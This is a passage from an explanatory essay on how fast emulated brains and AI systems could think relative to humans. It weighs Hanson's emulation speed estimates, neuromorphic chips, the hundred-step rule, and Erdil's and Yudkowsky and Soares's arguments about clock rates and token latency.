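The cost of running a copied brain is roughly proportional to its speed only within a certain range. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains Hanson's reasoning about slow copies: a copy that runs at half speed needs half the computing power but almost as much memory, so slowing it further eventually saves very little. At the fast end, every neuron has as much hardware as its calculation can use in parallel, and more processors no longer help. Hanson calls the fastest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional the "top cheap" speed. In a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he puts it at perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond it, each further gain costs more than the last, and the cost rises without limit as the speed approaches a physical maximum of perhaps a billion times human speed.

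*Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book on this subject, estimates that a copied brain could run about a million times faster than a real one if a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 circuit cycles. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, more than ten billion times faster. Hanson thinks 10,000 cycles is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many, though he warns that expensive energy and cooling would lower the highest speed at which copies could run cheaply.

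The million-fold speedup assumes the fastest known switches. An ordinary processor completes a cycle in about a third of a nanosecond, or 60 million cycles in 20 milliseconds. At 10,000 cycles per neuron firing, the speedup falls to 6,000. Even 10,000 cycles is a tight allowance. A simulation with a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds takes 200 steps to cover 20 milliseconds, which leaves 50 cycles per step to update the neuron and collect the signals that other neurons have sent to it.

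Because a given piece of thinking costs about the same at any speed in the proportional range, Hanson argues that other factors determine how fast minds run, and several of these favour fast minds. Faster teams help projects that are racing against competitors. A single fast mind can do two closely related tasks when coordinating two slower workers would be awkward, so Hanson expects software designers and managers to run faster than most. Workers who sleep and take leisure at high speed are away from the job for less outside time. Because minds at very different speeds find it hard to talk to each other, he also expects common standard speeds, about a factor of eight apart.

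Signal delay limits faster minds more than slower ones. A copy running a thousand times faster than a person can hold a natural conversation only with partners within 15 kilometres. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which would feel to the copy like a tenth of a second, about the fastest a person can react. At a million times human speed, the limit shrinks to 15 metres.

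His typical speed is about 1,000 times human, give or take a factor of four. He bases this largely on how quickly he expects an economy of copied brains to grow. If the economy doubles about once a month, the skills a worker learns go out of date within months. At a thousand times human speed, a century of experience takes 36.5 days, so a whole career fits into roughly one doubling. The chapter *Variations* adds that the first copies would run near human speed and move early to around 1,000 times that, and that speeds might then slowly fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

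In Hanson's account, a copy running a million times faster than a human is therefore an expensive luxury. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he uses this cost to argue against people who imagine a million top researchers at that speed finishing centuries of AI research in a fraction of a second. Each researcher would cost at least as much as a million copies at human speed, so the team would cost at least as much as a trillion such copies. An economy able to spend that much on one project would already have been growing for a long time.

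### Speed or copies

The same hardware can run one fast copy or many slower ones. This choice came up repeatedly in Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 blog exchange, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson expected companies to start selling copies once they cost less than "speedup-adjusted" wages, so a copy running at ten times human speed would need to cost less than the wages of ten people. He thought owners would assign the faster copies to priority projects, such as better computer chips.

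Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, described a more dramatic scenario. A project whose copies cost less than human engineers could run a few of them very fast until they mastered a subject, then duplicate them. In one of his examples, the copies study for a hundred years in eight hours, about 110,000 times human speed, then split into a million copies running at a thousand times human speed. He recognized that hardware would limit this. If running one brain at human speed takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, each student needs about 10²³ FLOP/s, and the million copies together need 10²⁷, equal to a billion Frontier supercomputers.

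Hanson and Shulman both expected engineers to make the software much more efficient. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut a copied brain's computation by several orders of magnitude without understanding how it worked, and thought that people who did understand it could improve the minds themselves. He called Hanson's scenario "more of the same but faster". Hanson answered that the reduction would be relative to a first emulation that would probably be far more detailed than necessary. Sandberg and Bostrom's report supports him on this point, saying that early emulations may need finer detail than later ones, before experience shows what can be left out. Simulating spikes instead of small molecules would cut the computation by a factor of ten million, but engineers could not make that change if the brain needs the finer detail.

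### Limits on adding hardware

Cost rises in proportion to speed when the extra speed comes from more processors working in parallel. Raising the clock rate of the same processors is less efficient, because power use rises faster than speed.

Adding processors to run a copied brain faster increases the signal traffic each processor must handle. Each one simulates a smaller piece of the brain, and a smaller piece has more surface for its volume. Suppose engineers cut the brain into cubes, one per processor, and the signals entering a cube are proportional to its surface. At a thousand times human speed, each processor can handle a cube with a thousandth of the volume it could handle at human speed. The cube's surface is a hundred times smaller, but signals cross it a thousand times as often, so the traffic per processor rises tenfold. At a million times human speed, it rises a hundredfold.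 The calculation per processor stays the same, but the network between processors has to improve.

Sandberg and Bostrom cite early practical evidence that more hardware can speed up brain simulations. A 2006 simulation sped up in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, and at 8,192 it had an overhead of 23 percent. They name communication between processors as the main bottleneck. Programmers had reduced this communication by sending only the time and origin of each spike, and by combining all the spikes bound for one processor into a single message.

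### How fast real simulations have run

Researchers have run large networks of model neurons at very different speeds. The last column of the table is the number of neurons multiplied by the speed, which gives the number of neurons the same machine could run in real time if halving the network doubled the speed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Model | Speed relative to biology | Real-time equivalent | Source |
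|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum cells on a Cray supercomputer, 2000 | 244,000 | 16 large cells in great detail, the rest simpler | 4,500 times slower | 54 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Izhikevich's cluster of 27 processors, 2005 | 100 billion | connections recomputed when needed | about 4 million times slower | 24,000 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Cortex model on an IBM Blue Gene, 2006 | 22 million | six compartments, membrane currents | 5,942 times slower | 3,700 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
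| Network on a 4,096-processor Blue Gene, 2007 | 8 million | simple spiking neurons | 10 times slower | 800,000 | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| IBM on the Sequoia supercomputer, 2012 | 530 billion | simplified neurons | 1,500 times slower | 350 million | Popular Science |
| Neurogrid, 2013 | 1 million | analog circuits | same speed | 1 million | Popular Science |
| Heidelberg chip, described in 2019 | 384 | analog circuits | about 100,000 times faster | 38 million | Ravindran |

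Most brain simulations have run slowly because of choices researchers made. Sandberg and Bostrom observe that researchers pick a model large enough to fill the computer and simulate the few seconds they need to compare with an experiment, at whatever speed a computing centre will allow. In 2008 most simulations ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, and a few were close to real time. Izhikevich ran a simulation the size of a human brain on only 27 processors by sacrificing speed, taking 50 days to simulate one second of activity. His machine repeatedly recomputed the connections because it could not store them. That would not work for an emulation, which has to keep a particular person's connections.

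*Building a Silicon Brain* (Ravindran, 2019) describes IBM's large 2012 brain simulation as the culmination of almost ten years of work by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, who had started with models of rodent and cat brains. The simulation used 1.5 million processors and 1.5 million gigabytes of memory. Modha estimated that running it in real time would have needed 12 gigawatts, which is 1,500 times the 8 megawatts that Popular Science reported in 2013 as the supercomputer's power draw.

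The network had about six times as many neurons as a human brain, so a human-sized one would have needed about 2 gigawatts to run in real time and 2 terawatts to run a thousand times faster. Two terawatts is more than half of the world's average electricity production. An estimate based on Frontier is about a hundred times lower, partly because hardware improved in the ten years between the two machines and partly because the estimate assumes that a simulation can keep the whole machine busy.

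None of these networks was a copy of anyone's brain. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that modellers drew their neurons' properties from random distributions because they had no scanned data. The speeds therefore reflect hardware and modelling choices. A working emulation could need more computation per neuron, or less once engineers learn which details they can leave out.

### Chips that imitate neurons directly

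The last two machines in the table do not calculate each neuron's behaviour with a long series of digital instructions. A neuron's membrane stores electric charge and leaks it, and its voltage V follows approximately

C × dV/dt = g × (E − V) + I

where C is the capacitance of the membrane, g is how easily current leaks through it, E is the resting voltage and I is the current arriving from other cells. An engineer can build a small circuit that obeys the same equation. The circuit's voltage then changes as the neuron's voltage would, without any program working out the numbers. The pace depends on the ratio C / g, which is roughly 10 milliseconds in many neurons. If a designer makes the ratio a hundred thousand times smaller, the circuit goes through the same changes in a ten-millionth of a second.

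Neurogrid simulated a million neurons at the speed of biology on 5 watts. It used sixteen chips with 65,000 neurons each, with digital signals for communication between neurons and analog circuits for the rest. At the same power per neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 430 kilowatts, less than 1/4,000 of the power the IBM run would have needed, although a real machine of that size would also need power to carry signals between chips.

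The physicist Karlheinz Meier's group at Heidelberg University designed its chip for speed. The chip has 384 artificial neurons and 100,000 synapses and, according to Ravindran, runs about 100,000 times faster than the brain. It simulates a day of activity in less than a second and a year in just over five minutes, so researchers can watch slow processes such as learning repeatedly. The chip comes closer than any ordinary computer to Drexler's idea of one fast electronic part for each synapse. It also shows that, at least for simple models of neurons, electronic parts can go through the same sequence of changes as neurons in a tiny fraction of the time, which answers one objection to the million-fold prediction.

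The chip is much weaker evidence that a whole brain could run at that speed. A digital processor can use spare speed to simulate a larger network, handling thousands of neurons in turn, but each analog circuit represents only one neuron, however fast it runs. The table's real-time equivalent of 38 million neurons therefore measures only throughput. Matching a human brain would take about 220 million such chips to supply the neurons and a billion to supply 100 trillion synapses.

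Signal delay would also limit a machine this large. The 220 million chips that supply the neurons, at one square centimetre each, would cover a square about 150 metres on each side. Light crosses that distance in half a microsecond, while a nerve signal takes 1 to 15 milliseconds to cross a brain, which limits the speedup to between 2,000 and 30,000 times. Stacking the chips would shorten the distances, but engineers would then have to remove heat from the middle of the stack. A more detailed model makes the problem much worse, because simulating voltages and ion channels in a human brain means tracking about 10¹⁶ separate quantities, each of which would need its own circuit in a purely analog machine.

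## The case that clock rate says little about the speed of thought

Many critics of the million-fold prediction argue that brains and computers are organised too differently for the relative speed of their parts to show how fast either thinks. Much of this objection was already in print in the 1950s.

### Von Neumann's comparison

Von Neumann (1958), in *The Computer and the Brain*, compared neurons with the vacuum tubes and transistors of his day on speed, size and energy use. His figure for a neuron's speed depended on whether he counted its response time or its recovery time. A pulse that arrives at a synapse can set off a pulse in the next cell within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but that cell then takes about 15 milliseconds to recover fully. Von Neumann considered the recovery time more important, because a part must recover before a machine can use it again.

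| | Neuron | Tube or transistor, 1950s | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to react and recover | about 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | artificial parts, 10,000 to 100,000 times |
| Space per part | 10⁻⁷ cubic centimetres | 10 to 100 cubic centimetres | neurons, 100 million to a billion times |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts or more | neurons, 100 million to a billion times |

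With the shorter reaction time, the artificial parts would have been ahead by only a few hundred to a few thousand times.

Von Neumann divided the neurons' advantage in size by their disadvantage in speed and calculated that, for the same total volume or power, neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as artificial components. He expected an efficient brain to do many things at once with many slow parts, while an efficient computer would do one thing after another with fewer, faster parts.

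He then warned against taking the factor of 10,000 at face value, because serial and parallel work are not freely interchangeable. A serial procedure may be impossible to make parallel, or may require a different method. Converting a parallel procedure to a serial one usually takes more memory, because the machine has to store early results while it works on later ones. He therefore expected brains and computers to differ widely in their logical structure, which makes it hard to match the steps of one with those of the other.

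Near the end of the book he argued that the brain's calculations must also have less "depth" than ordinary mathematics, meaning fewer operations in sequence, because neurons signal imprecisely and small errors grow along a chain of calculations. Luo similarly writes in Nautilus that a computer program is largely a long sequence of steps, so each step has to be very precise.

Von Neumann's figures for size and energy are long out of date. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors and draws 700 watts, or about nine billionths of a watt per transistor, compared with his figure of one billionth for a neuron. Now that transistors are tiny and use little power, designers no longer have to build machines that do one thing at a time, and AI chips perform many thousands of operations at once.

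Clock rates have hardly risen. *Are Speed Superintelligences Feasible for Modern ML*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2022, noted that Intel sold a 3 GHz processor in 2002. The highest standard clock rate it cited for a commercial processor was 5.5 GHz, on an IBM chip from 2012, and record attempts with extreme cooling had stayed below 9 GHz. It concluded that a distant successor to the language model GPT-3 would not have much faster serial processing, because the growth in computing power was coming from parallel hardware.

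Von Neumann also doubted that a neuron was a single basic part. If a cell responds only to particular combinations of incoming signals, he wrote, it makes more sense to count synapses than cells, which would raise the number of basic parts by a factor of 10 to 100. Comparing one transistor with one neuron may therefore mean comparing a simple switch with a small circuit.

### The hundred-step rule

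In 1982, the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard used the slowness of neurons to work out how the brain must be organised. A person can recognise a face or a word in about half a second. A neuron needs around five milliseconds to collect its inputs and respond, so the brain has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. This limit, which Bostrom also gives, became known as the hundred-step rule. A conventional program might run millions of instructions one after another for the same task, so it could not be a good model of how the brain does it.

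Feldman (1984), in *Computational Constraints from Biology*, called the "remarkably small number of sequential time steps" the most obvious constraint on theories of the mind. Another was limited wiring, since each neuron connects to fewer than about 300,000 others, the square root of the total number of neurons.

The hundred-step rule can also support the prediction of a million-fold speedup, but only if the machine matches all the work that the brain does in parallel during each step. If a person recognises a face in half a second, using a hundred steps, a machine that completed each step in five nanoseconds would be a million times faster. But if the brain has 100 trillion synapses and an average neuron fires once per second, the synapses pass on about 50 trillion signals in that half second. A processor that handled a billion signals per second, one at a time, would need almost 14 hours.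 It would be 100,000 times slower than the person, although its clock ran millions of times faster than the neurons.

A University of Hong Kong philosophy page points out two weaknesses in the rule. First, the number of steps depends on how much each step does. Pressing a "print" button is one step for the user, but the printer then has to print every letter. Similarly, one neuron adding up a thousand inputs could count as one step or as a thousand. Second, conventional AI programs, which manipulate symbols by explicit rules, could also run in parallel.

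Others have drawn too much from the hundred-step rule. In his book *On Intelligence*, the engineer Jeff Hawkins used it to argue that the brain must retrieve answers from memory, because a hundred steps are too few to calculate them. In *100-Step rule*, a thread on a forum about Hawkins's ideas, a reader objected that activity spreads quickly from cell to cell. If every active neuron set off three others that were not yet active, activity would reach the whole brain in 23 steps. With a thousand connections per neuron, four steps would be enough. Real activity overlaps a great deal and spreads less widely, but a hundred steps still allow an enormous amount of calculation.

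### Ten stages of vision

Vision may need even fewer steps. The brain can recognise an object in under 300 milliseconds, and the signal crosses only about ten synapses between the retina and the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway, where cells respond to whole objects. Image-recognition programs often use many more than ten layers.

The brain probably does more processing than a count of synapses along the shortest route suggests. According to MIT, Kohitij Kar, James DiCarlo and colleagues found in 2019 that primates need some recurrent circuits, which send signals back to earlier stages, to recognise objects quickly. Monkeys in the study identified objects more accurately than computer models whose signals only moved forward. Three hundred milliseconds would allow about 60 steps of five milliseconds each, so signals have time to go around several loops.

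The figure of ten synapses comes from a comment under the 2022 LessWrong question. The commenter thought it highly unlikely that early human-level AI would have thoughts at a processor's clock rate, because a thought in such a system corresponds more closely to a forward pass than to a single processor operation. Large models already completed a pass within about a factor of ten of the brain's reaction time, which the commenter put at 100 milliseconds. Fairly easy improvements in hardware and software might allow 100 to 1,000 passes per second, or somewhat more. At one token per pass, that would be about 23 to 230 times the speed of conversation.

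An answer to *Are Speed Superintelligences Feasible for Modern ML* explains why the brain can work with such slow parts. A deadline limits how many layers a network can run in sequence, but not how wide each layer can be.

Even within the brain, the speed of the parts does not explain the speed of behaviour. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), a paper by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, estimates that people act at about 10 bits per second, while their senses take in about a billion bits per second. The paper describes this ratio of about 100 million to one as largely unexplained.

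Typing illustrates the lower figure. English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the average typist in Dhakal and colleagues' experiment produced about four bits per second, and someone typing 120 words per minute produces ten. Zheng and Meister consider it part of the puzzle that people can do only one thing at a time. A machine with a different design might not share that limit, or might have a worse one, so its speedup over a person could be larger or smaller than the ratio of its parts' speed to that of neurons.

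### Why a token took 20 milliseconds in 2024

By 2024, critics could check the prediction against working language models. The LessWrong post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024) traces the delays inside Nvidia's A100, one of the chips that ran them. Ege Erdil was then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI.

The A100 runs at up to 1.41 billion cycles per second, but no useful piece of work fits into one cycle. The chip has to fetch numbers from its caches, which are small stores of fast memory, and each fetch takes tens or hundreds of cycles. A language model's work is almost all matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies and adds large tables of numbers, and setting up each multiplication also takes time. Erdil found that even the smallest one took about 4.5 microseconds.

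| Operation on an A100 | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the nearest cache (L1) | about 21 nanoseconds | about 30 |
| Reading from the next cache (L2) | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | about 100 microseconds | about 141,000 |
| One token (200 efficient multiplications) | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

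Preparing a multiplication takes the same time whatever its size, so a very small one leaves most of the chip's capacity unused. To get close to the chip's advertised speed, a multiplication has to be large enough to last about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers and at least two multiplications per layer that have to run in sequence. The figure of two already assumes a design that runs two parts of each layer in parallel, which roughly halves the number of sequential steps. Two hundred multiplications of 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds, so one stream of text could grow by about 50 tokens per second.

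The limit of 50 tokens per second applies only if the owner wants to use the chip efficiently. Two hundred multiplications at the 4.5-microsecond minimum would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing about 1,100 tokens per second with most of the chip idle. In practice, a large model's multiplications are too big to finish that quickly on one chip, and dividing them among several chips adds delays.

Serving many users at once keeps the chip busy. An A100 can perform about 6 trillion operations in 20 milliseconds at its peak rate of 312 trillion per second. A forward pass through a leading model of the time took between 100 billion and a trillion operations, so the chip could have done enough arithmetic for roughly 6 to 60 streams at once, each still limited to about 50 tokens per second.

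Erdil described this speed, about 37 words per second, as not too far from human reading speed. It is 9 times as fast as the average person reads, 11 times as fast as people talk and 44 times as fast as they type. His figure is for the chips and models of early 2024, and some services have since delivered text many times faster.

Speed also depended on how good the output had to be. A model with fewer layers produces text faster, but the text is usually worse. Erdil noted that GPT-3.5 produced tokens faster than its more capable successor, GPT-4, but he thought GPT-4 "thinks faster" on a difficult problem.

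### Erdil's argument from total computation

Erdil argued that even this modest lead disappears when one compares throughput. He put the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the same as one H100. That would be enough to run a leading model of 2024 at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. By this measure, a brain does 20 to 200 times as much computation per second as a model that writes 50 tokens per second. He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

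He proposed comparing total computation across all machines and all people. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s. He wrote that if all AI systems together performed many times more operations per second than this, there would be a good case that their thinking had become faster in an important sense. One commenter replied that serial speed matters more for the pace of history, since a machine 10 to 100 times faster than a person could fit decades of thinking into a year.

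The figure of 10¹⁵ is uncertain. It matches a central estimate in Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods:

- The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks.
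- The functional method takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit. With 20 watts and the minimum given earlier, a brain could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.
- The communication method uses the amount of information that moves between the brain's parts. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly.

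Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method and found 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match the brain's performance with the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

The next table repeats Erdil's calculation with each of these figures.

| Brain's computing power, FLOP/s | Place in Carlsmith's estimates | Speed at which it could run a leading model of 2024 |
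|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | low end of the plausible range | 10 to 100 tokens per second |
| 10¹⁵ | more likely than not enough | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | high end of the plausible range | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 10²¹ | under 10 percent chance that more is required | 1 billion to 10 billion |

At the low end of Carlsmith's estimates, a brain has about as much computing power as a model needs to write 50 tokens per second, so Erdil's claim that the brain does far more computation than the model does not hold. Carlsmith warned that the science was far from settled and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. His figures also leave out memory and the speed of moving data, which a real computer would also need.

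Erdil also uses Carlsmith's estimate to answer a different question from the one Carlsmith asked, which was how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. Carlsmith did not claim that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and he stressed that his estimates do not give a unique "equivalent" of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁸ for a model that tracks every spike is higher partly because they wanted to copy a particular brain, while Carlsmith's machine can perform the tasks in any way that works.

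### Replies to Erdil

Some readers doubted that anybody made the argument Erdil was attacking. One commenter recalled a debate with Hanson in which Yudkowsky said that processors run at a billion cycles per second and brains at 1 to 100, and that the only barrier was that processors ran "spreadsheet algorithms" instead of the brain's. Another commenter agreed that dividing the two rates was the wrong calculation but still expected future AI to think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than people.

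Several replies addressed the comparison of total computation. One commenter wrote that a chip's FLOP/s measures results a user can get out of it, while the brain's figure is a guess about what happens inside the brain. Even if simulating every neuron takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a program might produce the same thoughts with much less, for example by skipping calculations that don't affect the outcome. Erdil answered that better software could also reduce the computation GPT-4 needs, but people still care how much it uses today.

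His answer is reasonable as a measure of how much computation each system uses, but weaker as a measure of speed. If the brain wastes most of its computation, a model can think as well with far less, and the brain's greater throughput doesn't show that it thinks faster.

The same commenter calculated that fifty tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 lines per hour, easily a hundred times what an average programmer writes. A model running continuously could produce about 150 million lines in a year. The commenter conceded that the comparison was less meaningful because the models of 2024 could write mostly routine code. That limitation matters much less now that models match people at many intellectual tasks. Erdil did not deny that AI systems could be faster than people, but he denied that they were ten million times faster and wanted any comparison to take quality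 into account.

Another reader wrote that whenever people have got a computer to do a task at all, it has done the task "far far faster" than humans, beginning with arithmetic. Erdil replied that this groups together very different speedups. A person types about one word per second, and he estimated that a model at 50 tokens per second wrote about 20. For multiplying 32-bit whole numbers, which have up to ten digits, he put the computer's advantage at a factor of ten billion or more. That figure is conservative. A person with pencil and paper needs several minutes to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and a processor needs about a nanosecond, so the factor is over 100 billion.

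The gap between 20 and ten billion is strong evidence against estimating thinking speed from component speed. The same kind of hardware does both multiplication and token generation, but a multiplication takes a few clock cycles, while a token took about 28 million on the A100. By the formula speedup = N / k, the hardware's advantage shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Erdil also used chess as an example. In 1997, IBM's chess supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Programs on ordinary computers were weaker, but Erdil argued that they could have played at the same level given far more time per move than their human opponents. Another commenter doubted this, because the programs of that period ran on computers with little memory, and because the number of possible continuations grows so quickly that extra time helped them less than it helped people. If Erdil is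 right, the programs could match a champion only by playing far more slowly, even though their processors ran millions of times faster than neurons.

Other commenters thought Erdil had described the limits of a particular chip, not of machine thought. A machine with enough circuits could multiply two tables of numbers in a few steps by doing all the multiplications at once and then adding the results in pairs, halving the number of values each round. For tables 10,000 numbers wide, that takes one round of multiplication and 14 rounds of addition. Two hundred such jobs in a row need about 3,000 rounds, compared with the 28 million clock cycles in Erdil's estimate. Most of those cycles went on moving data, starting jobs and sharing a limited number of arithmetic circuits. One commenter proposed dedicated chips with a separate multiplier for every connection in the network, but expected buyers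 to get more value from slower systems that share their hardware.

Another defence of the clock comparison, made by a commenter, is based on heat. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If its active layer is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, compared with about 0.01 in the brain. The commenter argued that this 100,000-fold difference leaves room to run the brain's computations much faster in silicon, and that the ratio of clock rate to firing rate is a convenient summary of that room. But part of the difference arises because a chip uses more energy for each operation. By Erdil's figures, an H100 needs 35 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of computation, which would reduce the factor to about 3,000. A processor can also shed its heat only because it is a thin layer with a cooler pressed against it.

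Erdil thought AI systems might well come to do most tasks 10 to 100 times faster than people. He expected the gain to come from better software and greater throughput, not from the short delays that the ratio of clock rate to neurons' firing rate seems to imply.

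## How many machine operations equal one step of human thought

Erdil and the writers he criticised agree on how fast transistors and neurons work. They disagree on how many cycles of each go into a given thought. A person's time for a thought is the number of neural cycles it takes divided by the firing rate. A machine's time is the number of clock cycles it takes divided by the clock rate. Dividing the first time by the second gives the speedup:

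speedup = (clock rate / firing rate) × (neural cycles per thought / clock cycles per thought)

A neural cycle here means the shortest time between two spikes of a fast neuron, 5 milliseconds at 200 spikes per second. In the formula speedup = N / k, N is the ratio that Bostrom calculated. The classic argument assumed that the other factor, 1/k, was near one, usually without discussion.

### One spoken word

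A person who speaks at 150 words per minute, somewhat below the conversational average, takes 0.4 seconds per word, or 80 neural cycles. A language model that needs 20 milliseconds per token, Erdil's figure for early 2024 hardware, takes about 27 milliseconds per word, or 53 million clock cycles at 2 GHz.

speedup = (2 billion / 200) × (80 / 53 million) ≈ 15

The first factor is ten million and the second is about 1.5 millionths. At the average conversational rate of 196 words per minute, the same calculation gives a speedup of 11.

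The table runs the calculation backwards, from a speedup to the number of clock cycles that the machine may spend.

| Speedup over speech | Time per word | Clock cycles per word at 2 GHz | Clock cycles per neural cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 microseconds | 800 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 40 microseconds | 80,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 milliseconds | 800,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 27 milliseconds | 53 million | 670,000 |
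| 1 | 0.4 seconds | 800 million | 10 million |

A machine that speaks a million times faster than a person has 800 clock cycles for each word. On an A100, that is enough for about 27 reads from the nearest cache, one after another, or two to four reads from the next one. The smallest matrix multiplication takes about 6,300 cycles, so the chip could not finish one within 800.

The speedup of 15 is 0.4 seconds divided by 27 milliseconds, so it does not depend on the clock rate or the firing rate. A firing rate of 100 would double the first factor but reduce the number of neural cycles per word to 40. Using the A100's own clock rate of 1.41 GHz would lower both the first factor and the number of clock cycles per word by 30 percent. Predicting a speedup from the two rates therefore requires an estimate of the second factor that does not come from timing the finished machine.

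One reader of *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objected that Erdil's criticism also applies to brains, since the time between two spikes is too short for a useful piece of thinking. That is true, but a person needs only 80 neural cycles per word. The second factor would equal one only if a person needed 53 million, which would take three days per word.

### A thousand operations per spike

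In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares write that transistors can switch billions of times per second, while unusually fast neurons spike only a hundred times per second. They argue that even if the work of one spike took 1,000 transistor operations, existing hardware could run human-quality thinking 10,000 times faster. One billion switches per second divided by 100 spikes per second is ten million, and dividing that by 1,000 operations per spike gives 10,000.

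The speedup depends on the choice of firing rate. At Luo's maximum of 1,000 spikes per second, it would fall to 1,000-fold if each spike still took 1,000 operations.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the figure of 1,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a note on the book's website. They start with a deliberately crude model in which each neuron is either firing or not. Transistors store the current pattern of firing, and fixed circuits compute the next one. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they think it would probably leave out too much, because real spikes rise and fall at different rates. It also could not learn, because its circuits are fixed. So they suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron and must change 1,000 times in a row for every spike. This would be true if a pulse met 999 things along its path that each altered its strength,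 and no circuit could take a shortcut. They call this assumption very generous.

The 1,000 covers only the information that a spike passes on, not the computation that determines whether a neuron spikes. They know of no agreed estimate for that computation, but would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switches in a row.

Readers argued online about what counts as an operation in the figure of 1,000. Some critics took the operations to be transistor switches and thought 1,000 was far too low. One started from an estimate of one arithmetic operation per synapse per spike, or 1,000 operations for a neuron with 1,000 synapses, and thought these might take billions of transistor switches. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 20,000 transistors, so 1,000 multiplications could involve 20 million switches. If the machine made those switches one at a time, it would think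 at half human speed.

Defenders of the passage replied that the 1,000 refers to sequential steps, or clock cycles, and that any number of transistors can switch during each one. A multiplication takes around eight cycles on some designs, so 1,000 cycles are enough for more than a hundred multiplications in a row. This reading is correct, since Yudkowsky and Soares say in their note that the changes happen in series, and speed depends on serial steps.

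Their reading requires an enormous machine, however. If every synapse has its own multiplier, 86 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each need about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ transistors, the number in 21 million H100 chips. "Existing hardware" in the passage has to mean existing transistors. The claim is false for existing AI chips running existing models, which needed about 670,000 clock cycles per neural cycle in the example above.

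In another exchange, a critic treated a lump of 7,000 fully connected neurons as a multiplication of two tables with 7,000 rows and columns each. That takes about 700 billion operations, or roughly a million clock cycles on an H100. Another reader pointed out that the neurons' current activity is a single column of numbers, not a whole table, which makes the job 7,000 times smaller. At the chip's peak speed, it would then take fewer than 200 cycles. In practice, the startup time for even the smallest multiplication on an A100 would raise that to about 6,300. The allowance of 1,000 cycles lies between these figures, so it is plausible for a small lump of simple neurons that has a chip to itself.

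A commenter under Erdil's post had already tried to reach a million-fold speedup by giving every connection its own circuit. The commenter assumed that a person reacts to an event in 300 milliseconds and subtracted the time that signals spend in the nerves. That left 187 milliseconds, enough for 187 layers of neurons at one millisecond each. A chip that needed ten cycles per layer would take 1,870 cycles. To run a million times faster than the neurons, it would need a clock rate of 10 GHz, or 6.25 GHz if it used the time saved by faster wiring. At 2 GHz, the whole reaction would still be about 320,000 times faster than a person's.

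The ten-cycle estimate is optimistic. It assumes one cycle for the multiplications and nine for the neuron's response, but adding 1,000 inputs in pairs alone takes ten rounds. Erdil also objected that a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres, which is too large an area for a signal to cross in one short clock cycle. The commenter replied that engineers could divide the machine into thousands of chips, each working on part of a layer.

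Los Alamos National Laboratory describes a project that aims for close to one machine operation per step of human thought. Its researchers and outside collaborators want to design a computer with as many artificial neurons as the human cerebral cortex has neurons, in a box of two square metres. Their calculations suggest that it could operate 250,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than the brain, but they have built only relatively small machines so far. That is the speed of the artificial neurons, and it would become a speed of thought only if somebody could make the network think.

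### How deep a forward pass is

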